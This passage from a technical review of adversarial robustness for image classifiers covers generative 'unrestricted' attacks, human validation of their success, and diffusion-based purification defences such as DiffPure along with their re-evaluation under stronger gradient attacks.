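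On MNIST, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, an early convolutional network, misclassify it as a 3. On photographs of churches and towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. These changes look natural, but a picture of a church with a new tower may be correctly labeled "tower". The classifier was also only 71.3% accurate on this two-class task, so it made many mistakes without any attack.

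Zhao and colleagues also trained a generator of sentences and used it to attack classifiers for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the statement that a man is walking his dog contradicts the statement that he is grilling. Changing the first statement to "The man is walking by the dog" made the simplest of three classifiers label it as following from the second. The most accurate classifier, TreeLSTM, changed its label only when the sentence had become "A man is winning a race".

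Machine translation has no class label to change, so the search looked for English sentences whose German translation lost a verb. In October 2017, Google Translate left out "eating" when it translated "People sitting in a living room eating" into German.

Finding an adversarial example for a more accurate classifier generally required a longer move in latent space. The table shows this alongside results from a small pilot study with human judges. "Natural" means that a digit looked handwritten or a sentence was grammatical. For the last column, judges chose which of two altered digits was closer to the original, or said whether an altered sentence was similar to its original.

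| Classifier attacked | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Natural | Close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, digits | 90.5% | 1.24 | 88% | 87% |
| LeNet, digits | 98.7% | 1.61 | 71% | 13% |
| LSTM, entailment | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM, entailment | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

Judges also found the method's changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time. These percentages are rough because the study used 20 digits, with 13 responses per question, and 20 sentence pairs, with four responses per question.

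A bigger problem is that these questions don't establish the label, since an image can look handwritten and still show a different digit from the original. The search checks only whether the classifier's answer changed, so even a perfect classifier would "fail" once a 3 had turned into a proper 8. Since the generator can draw every digit, a wide enough search will always find an image that changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class, and that some images seemed to belong to another class after large ones. The latent distance is still useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show that any particular image is an adversarial example.

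### Unrestricted adversarial examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made human judgement part of the definition. Three of the four had also worked on PixelDefend. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label that people give, and f(x) the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

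{x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

This set contains every ordinary adversarial example that still looks realistic after the perturbation, as well as every natural photograph that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker must find such images on demand.

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator g(z, y) receives a class y as well as a latent vector. A second classifier c trains alongside it and checks that the image shows the requested class. To get an image that people label y_s and the attacked classifier labels y_t, the attacker searches for a z that minimises

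L = −log f(y_t | g(z, y_s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y_s | g(z, y_s))

The first term rewards the wrong answer. The second keeps each of the m latent values within ε of its starting value in a random vector z⁰, because otherwise every search for a class might end at the same image. The third rewards images that the extra classifier c still assigns to the intended class.

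This last safeguard works only if c and f make different mistakes. Song and colleagues assume that the errors of c and f are relatively uncorrelated, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so an image could fool both.

A noise-augmented version adds a small perturbation to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

where the attacker optimises τ, an array of the same size as the image, together with z. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than ε_attack. The noise lets the attacker reach images that the generator can't draw by itself.

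### Success against defended classifiers

Five crowdworkers labelled each image, and the majority vote determined its label. Workers could also answer that the image was not a legitimate example of any class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the known labels, so the procedure is reliable for this task. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are harder for people to tell apart.

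The table covers adversarially trained classifiers. The last two columns give the overall success rates, for which human labels decided whether an image counted.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy without attack | Success of PGD | Generated images | Generated images with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
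| ResNet, CelebA gender labels | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows only that the networks resist ordinary attacks to some degree. PGD could change an image only by a limited amount, but any wrong label counted as a success. The generated images had no such limit, but the network had to give them a specific wrong label.

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers that had certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness. The proofs guarantee that perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel can fool the first classifier on at most 5.8% of digits and the second on at most 35%. For each classifier, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit that fooled it. People gave the intended label to 88.8% of the images that fooled the first classifier and 86.6% of those that fooled the second.

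Every image in this second test already fooled the classifier, so the two percentages measure how often the generator drew what it was supposed to draw. They don't measure how many searches the attacker needed. The results also vary widely between digits. People accepted 96% or more of the 8s but only 57.3% and 48.3% of the 1s.

The images transferred moderately well to other networks. Song and colleagues took the examples made against the MNIST network, removed those that people had rejected, and tested the rest on the classifier with the 5.8% limit. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.3% without added noise and to 63.0% with it.

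### What a guarantee within a budget leaves out

A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same for every image within ε of a given one, but this guarantee doesn't extend to newly drawn digits. If a white stroke on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixel values change by almost 1, about ten times the certified ε of 0.1, yet a reader still sees the same digit. Song and colleagues therefore say they haven't broken the certified defences, because the guarantees never covered such images.

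Computing a new certificate for the generated image doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that the classifier's label is stable. If the classifier mislabels a generated 3 as an 8, the certificate may prove that it also labels every nearby image as an 8.

Adversarial training has a similar gap. It trains the classifier on images close to real ones, but the generator produces digits in handwriting that may not occur near any real image.

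Tests based on generative models also detect these attacks poorly. If a test reconstructs an image using the same generator that produced it, a good search can reproduce the image almost exactly, leaving little error to detect. This is the case for the adversarial examples among Defense-GAN's own outputs. A likelihood test is little better, because the GAN was trained to match the same data as the density model.

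People can often tell the generated images from real ones. Song and colleagues showed participants pairs of real and adversarial digits and asked them to pick the adversarial one. Participants chose correctly 76.8% of the time for images aimed at one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. For PGD images with perturbation budgets large enough to fool the classifiers about as often, they chose correctly 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. A detector might therefore learn to recognise a particular generator's output, but it would also flag harmless generated images.

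### Generator errors that count as successes

Suppose an attacker generates 1,000 images and 90% of them receive a label other than the intended one. People then look at these 900 images and find that 20% don't show the intended class. Only 720 are real adversarial examples, so valid success is

0.90 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.72

or 72%. For some of the other 180 images, the classifier may even be right. If the generator tried to draw a 3 and produced an 8, "8" is the correct answer.

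The 20% has to come from the images that fooled the classifier, because the attack selects for the generator's mistakes. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 5% of its random outputs, and the classifier correctly labels 99% of the good images and labels every bad image as the digit it actually shows. Among 1,000 outputs, the classifier's label differs from the intended one on all 50 bad images and on about 10 of the 950 good ones. More than four fifths of the apparent adversarial examples are then generator errors, although about 95% of a random sample of the outputs would be correct. If the classifier is 99.9% accurate on good images, the share of generator errors rises to 98%.

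A directed search finds many more real errors than random sampling does, but it relies on the same signal. The search can lower its loss by fooling the classifier or by generating an image of something else, and the loss may not distinguish the two. This may be why the adversarial digits found for LeNet looked less natural than those found for the random forest. Mode collapse and blurred outputs make the problem worse because they leave fewer good images to choose from. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to avoid collapse.

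### From AT-GAN to evolutionary search

A separate search for every image is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead retrained the generator so that almost any latent vector gives an adversarial image. They first trained an ordinary class-conditional GAN, copied its generator, and adjusted the copy to minimise

α · H(f(G_attack(z, y)), y_t) + β · ‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖

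where H is the classification loss for the target label y_t and ρ is a little random noise. The second term keeps the new image close to the one that the original generator draws from the same vector. The finished generator made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for the earlier search.

AT-GAN had a success rate of 91.4% against an MNIST network adversarially trained with a multi-step attack, compared with 84.6% for the search and 5.9% for PGD. Against a CelebA network trained the same way, the rates were 99.6%, 89.8% and 11.4%.

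Wang and colleagues support their claim of realism with sample images, some of which they mark as unrealistic, and with two-dimensional maps of the data. The classes stayed separate on these maps when they mixed AT-GAN's images with real ones. This indirect evidence can't replace a vote on labels. They also prove that the adversarial images follow nearly the same distribution as the original generator's images if the two generators' outputs are close enough. However, the proof concerns the limit in which the difference between the outputs goes to zero, which also eliminates the attack.

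The validity problem is more obvious in Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*. They keep a population of latent vectors, select the best, combine parts of them and add random mutations. The better of their two scoring functions is

(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_k is its probability for the intended class k. The method needs no gradients.

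With this score, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the images generated on MNIST and 75% of those on CIFAR-10. The number of misclassified images varied widely by digit, with 108,399 for the digit 3 and 1,698 for the digit 9. The evolutionary method found 523,273 misclassified MNIST images in total, while a simpler local search with the same number of classifier evaluations found 410,017, so a large part of the success doesn't depend on the evolutionary steps.

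Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the images had high visual quality and that people could classify them correctly, but they report no human study. The MNIST runs alone produced 1.5 million images, too many for anyone to check. The score also rewards images that leave the classifier uncertain between two classes, and a digit halfway between a 3 and a 9 would make even a good classifier uncertain. If people rejected 30% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the 75% would fall to 52.5%. Labelling a random sample of a few hundred images would have been enough to estimate the correction.

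### Diffusion models as generators

Diffusion models produce more varied and detailed images than the small GANs in these experiments. An attacker can push the image towards the wrong label at each denoising step. The attacked classifier has usually not trained on noisy images, so its gradients are unreliable in the early steps.

*NatADiff* (2025) found in its first experiments that a better classifier gradient alone did not lead to natural adversarial images. Guidance that starts too far from a suitable image can also push the result off the image manifold. Because classifiers often rely on context, such as an object's usual surroundings, the method guides the diffusion model towards images of the true class that include features of the wrong one. This makes errors easier to find, but if a picture of one animal acquires enough features of another, people may disagree about which it shows.

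Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, try to preserve a particular object, such as one recognisable corgi, while its pose, viewpoint and background change. They write the distribution of adversarial images as a product,

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x | y_t) · p_dis(x | C)

where p_vic is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target label y_t, and p_dis is high for images that show the concept C. If C is a single photograph and distance is the squared ℓ2 norm, p_dis is a Gaussian around that photograph, which gives an ordinary perturbation attack. A whole concept spreads p_dis over many more images, so it is more likely to overlap with p_vic.

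To represent a concept, they took five or six photographs of an object, generated 30 more with another image model, and fine-tuned a diffusion model on the collection. They then generated ten adversarial images for each of 26 objects and 30 target labels and kept the best. When the target label ranked equally high for several images, they chose the image with the lowest confidence in that label under a conservative rule, and the one with the highest under an aggressive rule.

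The table compares success on a ResNet-50 with two measures of similarity to the original. Researchers often use image features from CLIP, a neural network, to compare pictures automatically.

| Attack | Success | Similarity, human judges | Similarity, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolours the image) | 1.2% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 6.0% | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 84.2% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
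| ProbAttack (diffusion, one photograph) | 59.2% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.8% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.8% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

If the human score is the share of images that kept the concept, and that share is the same among successful attacks, the valid success rate is about 94% with the conservative rule, 86% with the aggressive rule and 64% for DiffAttack. The automatic measure is misleading on its own, because NCF gets the highest score from CLIP and the lowest from people.

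Part of the lead comes from choosing among ten samples. With a single sample, the concept-based attack succeeded 81.4% of the time, slightly less often than DiffAttack. Its images also transferred poorly to other classifiers. The best rate was 11.5%, even when an attack counted as successful if the target label was among the classifier's top five answers. The ResNet-50 was an ordinary network, and Zhang and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers only by transfer, with success rates of at most 6.5%, so the results don't show how well the attack would work against a robust classifier whose gradients it could use. Zhang and colleagues list adversarial training and the detection of AI-generated content as possible countermeasures.

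### Asking people the right question

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, argue that earlier human studies of unrestricted attacks, including Song's, were too weak statistically to show that people can't notice the changes. Their own definition starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and sets three conditions for the altered image x′:

- People most often give x′ the same label as x.
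- The classifier gives x′ a different label.
- People's average rating of how real x′ looks differs from their rating of real images by at most a tolerance Δ.

They tested the third condition on three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks, all aimed at an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if a statistical test showed that the average ratings for real and altered photographs were within 0.2 of each other. Failing to find a difference wasn't enough to pass, because a small study may miss a large difference.

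None of the six attacks passed. The six included NCF, ACA, DiffAttack and ProbAttack (under the name AdvPP), but not the concept-based attack. GPT-4o consistently flagged altered images from only four of the six, so Fazlija and colleagues recommend it just as a preliminary screen.

Their ratings measure whether a picture looks edited, not whether its label is right, so a picture rated as realistic may still show the wrong animal. A green lizard recoloured purple may look fake to everyone and still be a lizard. Their definition also requires an original image, so they exclude images generated from scratch. For those, the essential human test is still the one Song and colleagues used, in which people label the images that fooled the classifier and can reject any that don't clearly show a class.

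## DiffPure and the move to diffusion models

Diffusion models can both attack images and clean them. Since 2022 they have largely replaced PixelCNNs and GANs in purification defences. They generate better images than either, and they are much easier to train than a GAN.

### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, one takes an image x, picks a time t at random and mixes in Gaussian noise n:

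x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

Here a_t falls from 1, which leaves the image untouched, to almost 0, which leaves only noise. A network n_θ receives the noisy image and the time, and training minimises

E‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the trainer added, so the correct answer is always known. No second network changes the target during training, so the cycling and vanishing gradients of GAN training don't arise. Every training image also contributes to the loss, which discourages the model from ignoring rare kinds of images.

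Diffusion models are slow to run. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, typically in 1,000 steps. Each step is a full pass through a large network, while a GAN needs one pass in total. Faster samplers take fewer, larger steps.

### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which uses only the last part of this process:

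1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen time t*, using the first formula above.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0, which removes the noise but also injects a little fresh randomness at each step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Diffusion time runs from 0 to 1, and the main experiments used t* = 0.1 or 0.075 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. The defender can use an existing diffusion model and classifier, and doesn't have to predict the attack.

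With the usual noise schedule, the noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 43 colour levels, while an attacker with a budget of 8 can change each value by at most 8. The noise therefore hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but not across the whole image. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8 has an ℓ2 length of about 443, ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Someone who knew both versions of the image could almost always tell which one the noise had been added to. The defence therefore depends on the network removing the perturbation when it denoises the image.

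Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. The theorem doesn't say how close they are at t* = 0.1. A second theorem limits the distance between the cleaned image and the original. With high probability, it is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*. The first term never shrinks, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, when there is no cleaning at all. It explains why too much noise does harm, but the evidence that some noise helps has to come from experiments. In these, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

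### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier using DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, three classifiers using DiffPure had robust accuracies between 40.93% and 44.39%, again higher than adversarial training achieved.

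DiffPure's advantage looked largest against attacks the defender hadn't prepared for. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

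All of this depends on the quality of the attacker's gradients. Backpropagation through the reverse process normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which needs more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

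In one experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, keeping the same diffusion model and t*. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could equally have made the attack weaker, which gave grounds to doubt the 70.64% figure.

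### Re-tests with better gradients

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the attack's gradients through a shortened copy of the reverse process. The copy removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes it small enough to backpropagate through directly. The attack still has to fool the full defence. They also replaced AutoAttack, which isn't well suited to randomised defences, with 200 steps of PGD.

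Both changes lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy. Under PGD, it was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, it was 63.60%. The advantage of random sampling also shrank. In a version with five denoising steps, the standard random sampler beat DDIM, which normally adds no fresh noise during denoising, by about eight points at one noise level and did no better at a higher one. Much of the original 31-point gap therefore probably came from a weak attack.

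Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a similar defence that steers the cleaned image towards the input to preserve its content. Under BPDA, an attack that treats the cleaner as the identity, accuracy was 74% to 76% whether the steering was absent, moderate or based on a structural similarity measure. With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with moderate steering and 6.88% with the structural similarity measure. Steering towards the input also steers towards the perturbation, a weakness that BPDA did not reveal.

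*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) attacks the diffusion process as well as the classifier. It adds a loss term that rewards perturbations for pushing the images in the reverse process away from the noisy images at the same time steps in the forward process. Because this term applies at many intermediate steps, its gradient doesn't have to travel back through the whole chain. To save memory, the attack stores only the images between steps and recomputes each step when the gradient reaches it.

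Gradient-free attacks did badly against DiffPure in their tests. SPSA, which had cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 10%, left DiffPure's at 83.37%. The original white-box attack beat the black-box ones, so DiffPure passed one standard check for obfuscated gradients. Yet evaluating DiffPure with that white-box attack had overstated its robustness by more than 20 percentage points.

Later tests used exact gradients. *ADBM* (2024) combined recomputation with many PGD steps and many random draws per step, and argues that the extra computation is justified because it avoids a false sense of security. It found that using fewer reverse steps made DiffPure much less robust with the standard random sampler but had little effect with DDIM. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* also recomputed every step, then tested each finished adversarial image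 on 50 new runs of the defence. Recomputation roughly doubles the time of an attack but keeps its memory use constant.

The table follows DiffPure through these tests. The CIFAR-10 column uses a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 and the ImageNet column a ResNet-50 at 4/255.

| Test | Gradients | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 70.64% | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | 46.84% | 38.71% |
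| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Recomputed, with an extra loss | 46.88% | 28.13% |
| MEFA, 2026 | Exact, checked on 50 runs | 42.75% | 22% |

The CIFAR-10 tests from 2023 onwards gave fairly similar results. The MEFA figure comes from 510 images and has a margin of error of about four points either way, so it doesn't show that the newest attack is much stronger. The decline on ImageNet is larger, but the last figure comes from only 100 images and has a margin of error of about eight points.

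Approximate gradients are still common. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used the surrogate process in all its experiments, citing Lee and Kim's finding that it was the greater threat to robustness. But their comparison was with the adjoint method on DiffPure, and they recommend exact gradients wherever memory allows. Exact gradients take a lot of computation. With 200 attack steps, 20 random draws and 100 denoising steps, an exact attack on one image runs the diffusion network about 400,000 times, not counting the backward passes. The surrogate did nearly as well as exact gradients against DiffPure, but it may not do so against a new defence.

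### One failure or many

DiffPure can give different answers for the same image, so its robust accuracy depends on how the tester counts failures as well as on the attack.

Suppose an adversarial image fools the defence in 20% of runs. An attacker who can submit it once succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker with ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

If the defender instead runs the defence 50 times and takes a majority vote, the attack almost never succeeds. The same image can therefore have a success rate of 20%, 89% or nearly zero, depending on the system. The 89% figure is the relevant one for a login page that allows unlimited attempts. But voting helps only when most runs classify the image correctly. If the image fools 60% of runs, the vote is wrong about 90% of the time.

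A tester can accidentally mix up these cases. An iterative attack runs the defence at every step, and a program that stops at the first wrong answer gives the attacker a new chance each time. Over 100 steps, an image that fails 2% of the time would fail at least once with probability 87%, even if the attack did nothing. Kang and colleagues recognised the problem and kept optimising images after their first failure, since one wrong answer doesn't show that an image usually fails.

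The MEFA study nevertheless found that the published figure for DiffAttack overstated the attack's success. It reran DiffAttack, saved the adversarial images and tested them again. DiffPure kept 55.49% accuracy with one run per image and 61.57% with 50 runs, compared with the published 46.88%. Attacks using exact gradients did bring DiffPure's accuracy down to about the published level, so that figure was still a roughly correct estimate of its robustness, even though DiffAttack had not reached it in the retest.

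Single runs are also noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one run per image. With 50 runs per image, it ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. Averaging 50 runs raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.00% to 93.33%, close to the classifier's 95.10% without purification.

*Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened diffusion defence that used nine steps, few enough to compute exact gradients, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 PGD iterations. The paper warns that random variation can make the defence misclassify images it otherwise classifies correctly. The 14.1% is not comparable with MEFA's 42.75%, because MEFA's figure describes the average behaviour of a different defence.

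### Does purification remove the perturbation?

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that much of the robustness comes from randomness rather than cleaning. It tested a setting in which randomness no longer hides the best attack direction, and concluded that diffusion defences, unlike adversarially trained classifiers, depend on random gradients to keep attackers from finding the most effective perturbations. The paper recommends measuring the two sources of robustness separately, and reports that further training can make a diffusion model better at cleaning.

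The randomness does provide some protection. An attacker who can't know the random draws in advance needs a perturbation that works for most of them, which is harder than finding one that works for a single draw. But the protection is weaker than it looks when the attacker can average over many draws or try again.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purification models respond to small changes in the input. Purification rarely restored the response to the clean image. More often it smoothed the perturbation or turned it in a consistent direction that an attacker can plan for.

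### Detectors that use diffusion scores

A diffusion model can also help detect adversarial examples. Its noise prediction gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of log p(x), which points towards more likely images. EPS-AD, a detector from 2023, adds noise to an image many times, averages the scores of the noisy copies, and compares this average with those of natural images. It doesn't need training on a particular classifier or attack.

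Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe this detector as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that exploit the diffusion model. They left it out of their main experiments, so they provide no new measurement of this weakness. Their own detector doesn't use a diffusion model. It uses the classifier's features to test a batch of inputs against a set of clean images. One statistic compares how widely the features of the two sets are spread. The other compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image.

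To set a threshold, the test shuffles the clean and suspicious images together many times and recalculates the combined statistic each time. In the experiments, the test was set to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of clean batches. The table gives the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 batches it detected at a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attacker tried to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low.

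| Batch size | PGD, ignoring the detector | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The feature-spread statistic alone detected every ordinary PGD batch of ten but only 18.6% of the adaptive batches. Combining the two signals detected many more of the adaptive batches, which suggests that an attacker finds it hard to suppress both together.

However, an attacker doesn't have to fill a whole batch with adversarial images. When 40 of 50 images were clean, the combined test detected only 35.0% of batches under ordinary PGD. An adaptive attacker who also diluted the batch would presumably evade detection more often. The test also can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the inputs, such as a new camera, can cause a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor that triggers other defences,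 and it is better suited to that than to deciding whether to accept a single image.

### Purification and adversarial training compared

Lee and Kim made the clearest side-by-side comparison. They also improved on DiffPure by cleaning each image eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two. The table shows robust accuracy. Each CIFAR-10 figure is the lower of the defence's results under PGD and AutoAttack, because adversarially trained networks do worse under AutoAttack and purification does worse under PGD.

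| Dataset and classifier | Best adversarial training | DiffPure | Repeated cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 46.84% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 51.13% | 56.88% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 39.11% | 38.71% | 42.15% |

Purification clearly loses on CIFAR-10 but wins on ImageNet. However, the ImageNet attack on purification used only 20 PGD steps instead of 200, and stronger attacks later cut DiffPure's ImageNet accuracy to 28.13% and 22%. The accuracy of Lee and Kim's method might well fall by a similar amount.

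Adversarial training has improved since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 survey kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, over 18 points more than the best purification result in the table. Chen and colleagues' slightly higher figure comes from a diffusion classifier, not from purification alone. Repeated cleaning is also slow. Its eight rounds take 470 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and Lee and Kim average ten runs, so labelling one small image takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion network, compared with one pass through an adversarially trained classifier.

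Adversarial training and DiffPure don't combine well either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with better gradients. Without purification, one such classifier was 69.03% accurate under attack. Its accuracy fell to 58.24% behind a diffusion model with moderate noise and 52.97% with more noise. PixelDefend had also failed to make an adversarially trained network more robust.

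### Which weaknesses came from the image model

Defense-GAN's cleaning could badly damage legitimate images, a problem that better generative models have solved. A diffusion model starts from a noisy copy of the actual input and has to restore only the detail that the noise has hidden. With 50 runs per image, DiffPure lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Some of the low robustness of earlier purifiers probably came from their image models too. The MEFA study also attacked a defence built on an energy-based model, which assigns each image an unnormalised likelihood and cleans it by taking 1,500 small, noisy steps towards higher likelihood. Its robust accuracy under exact gradients was 6.08%, close to PixelDefend's 9% under BPDA. How well the model matches the images also matters. CIFAR-10 classifiers had 7.65% robust accuracy with a diffusion model trained on pictures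 of food, compared with 35.48% with one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A good, well-matched image model therefore seems to add about 30 percentage points of robust accuracy, although these defences also differ in how they use randomness.

Even with a good image model, attackers can still find perturbations that survive the cleaning and change the label. A perfect model wouldn't prevent this, because the cleaning is meant to leave natural-looking images alone, including those the classifier gets wrong.

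Diffusion models do at least resist BPDA, the attack used against PixelDefend. In the MEFA tests, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA. But the long chain of steps that defeats BPDA also misled DiffPure's first evaluators. The same thing had happened with PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, and all three defences seemed robust until someone found a usable gradient.
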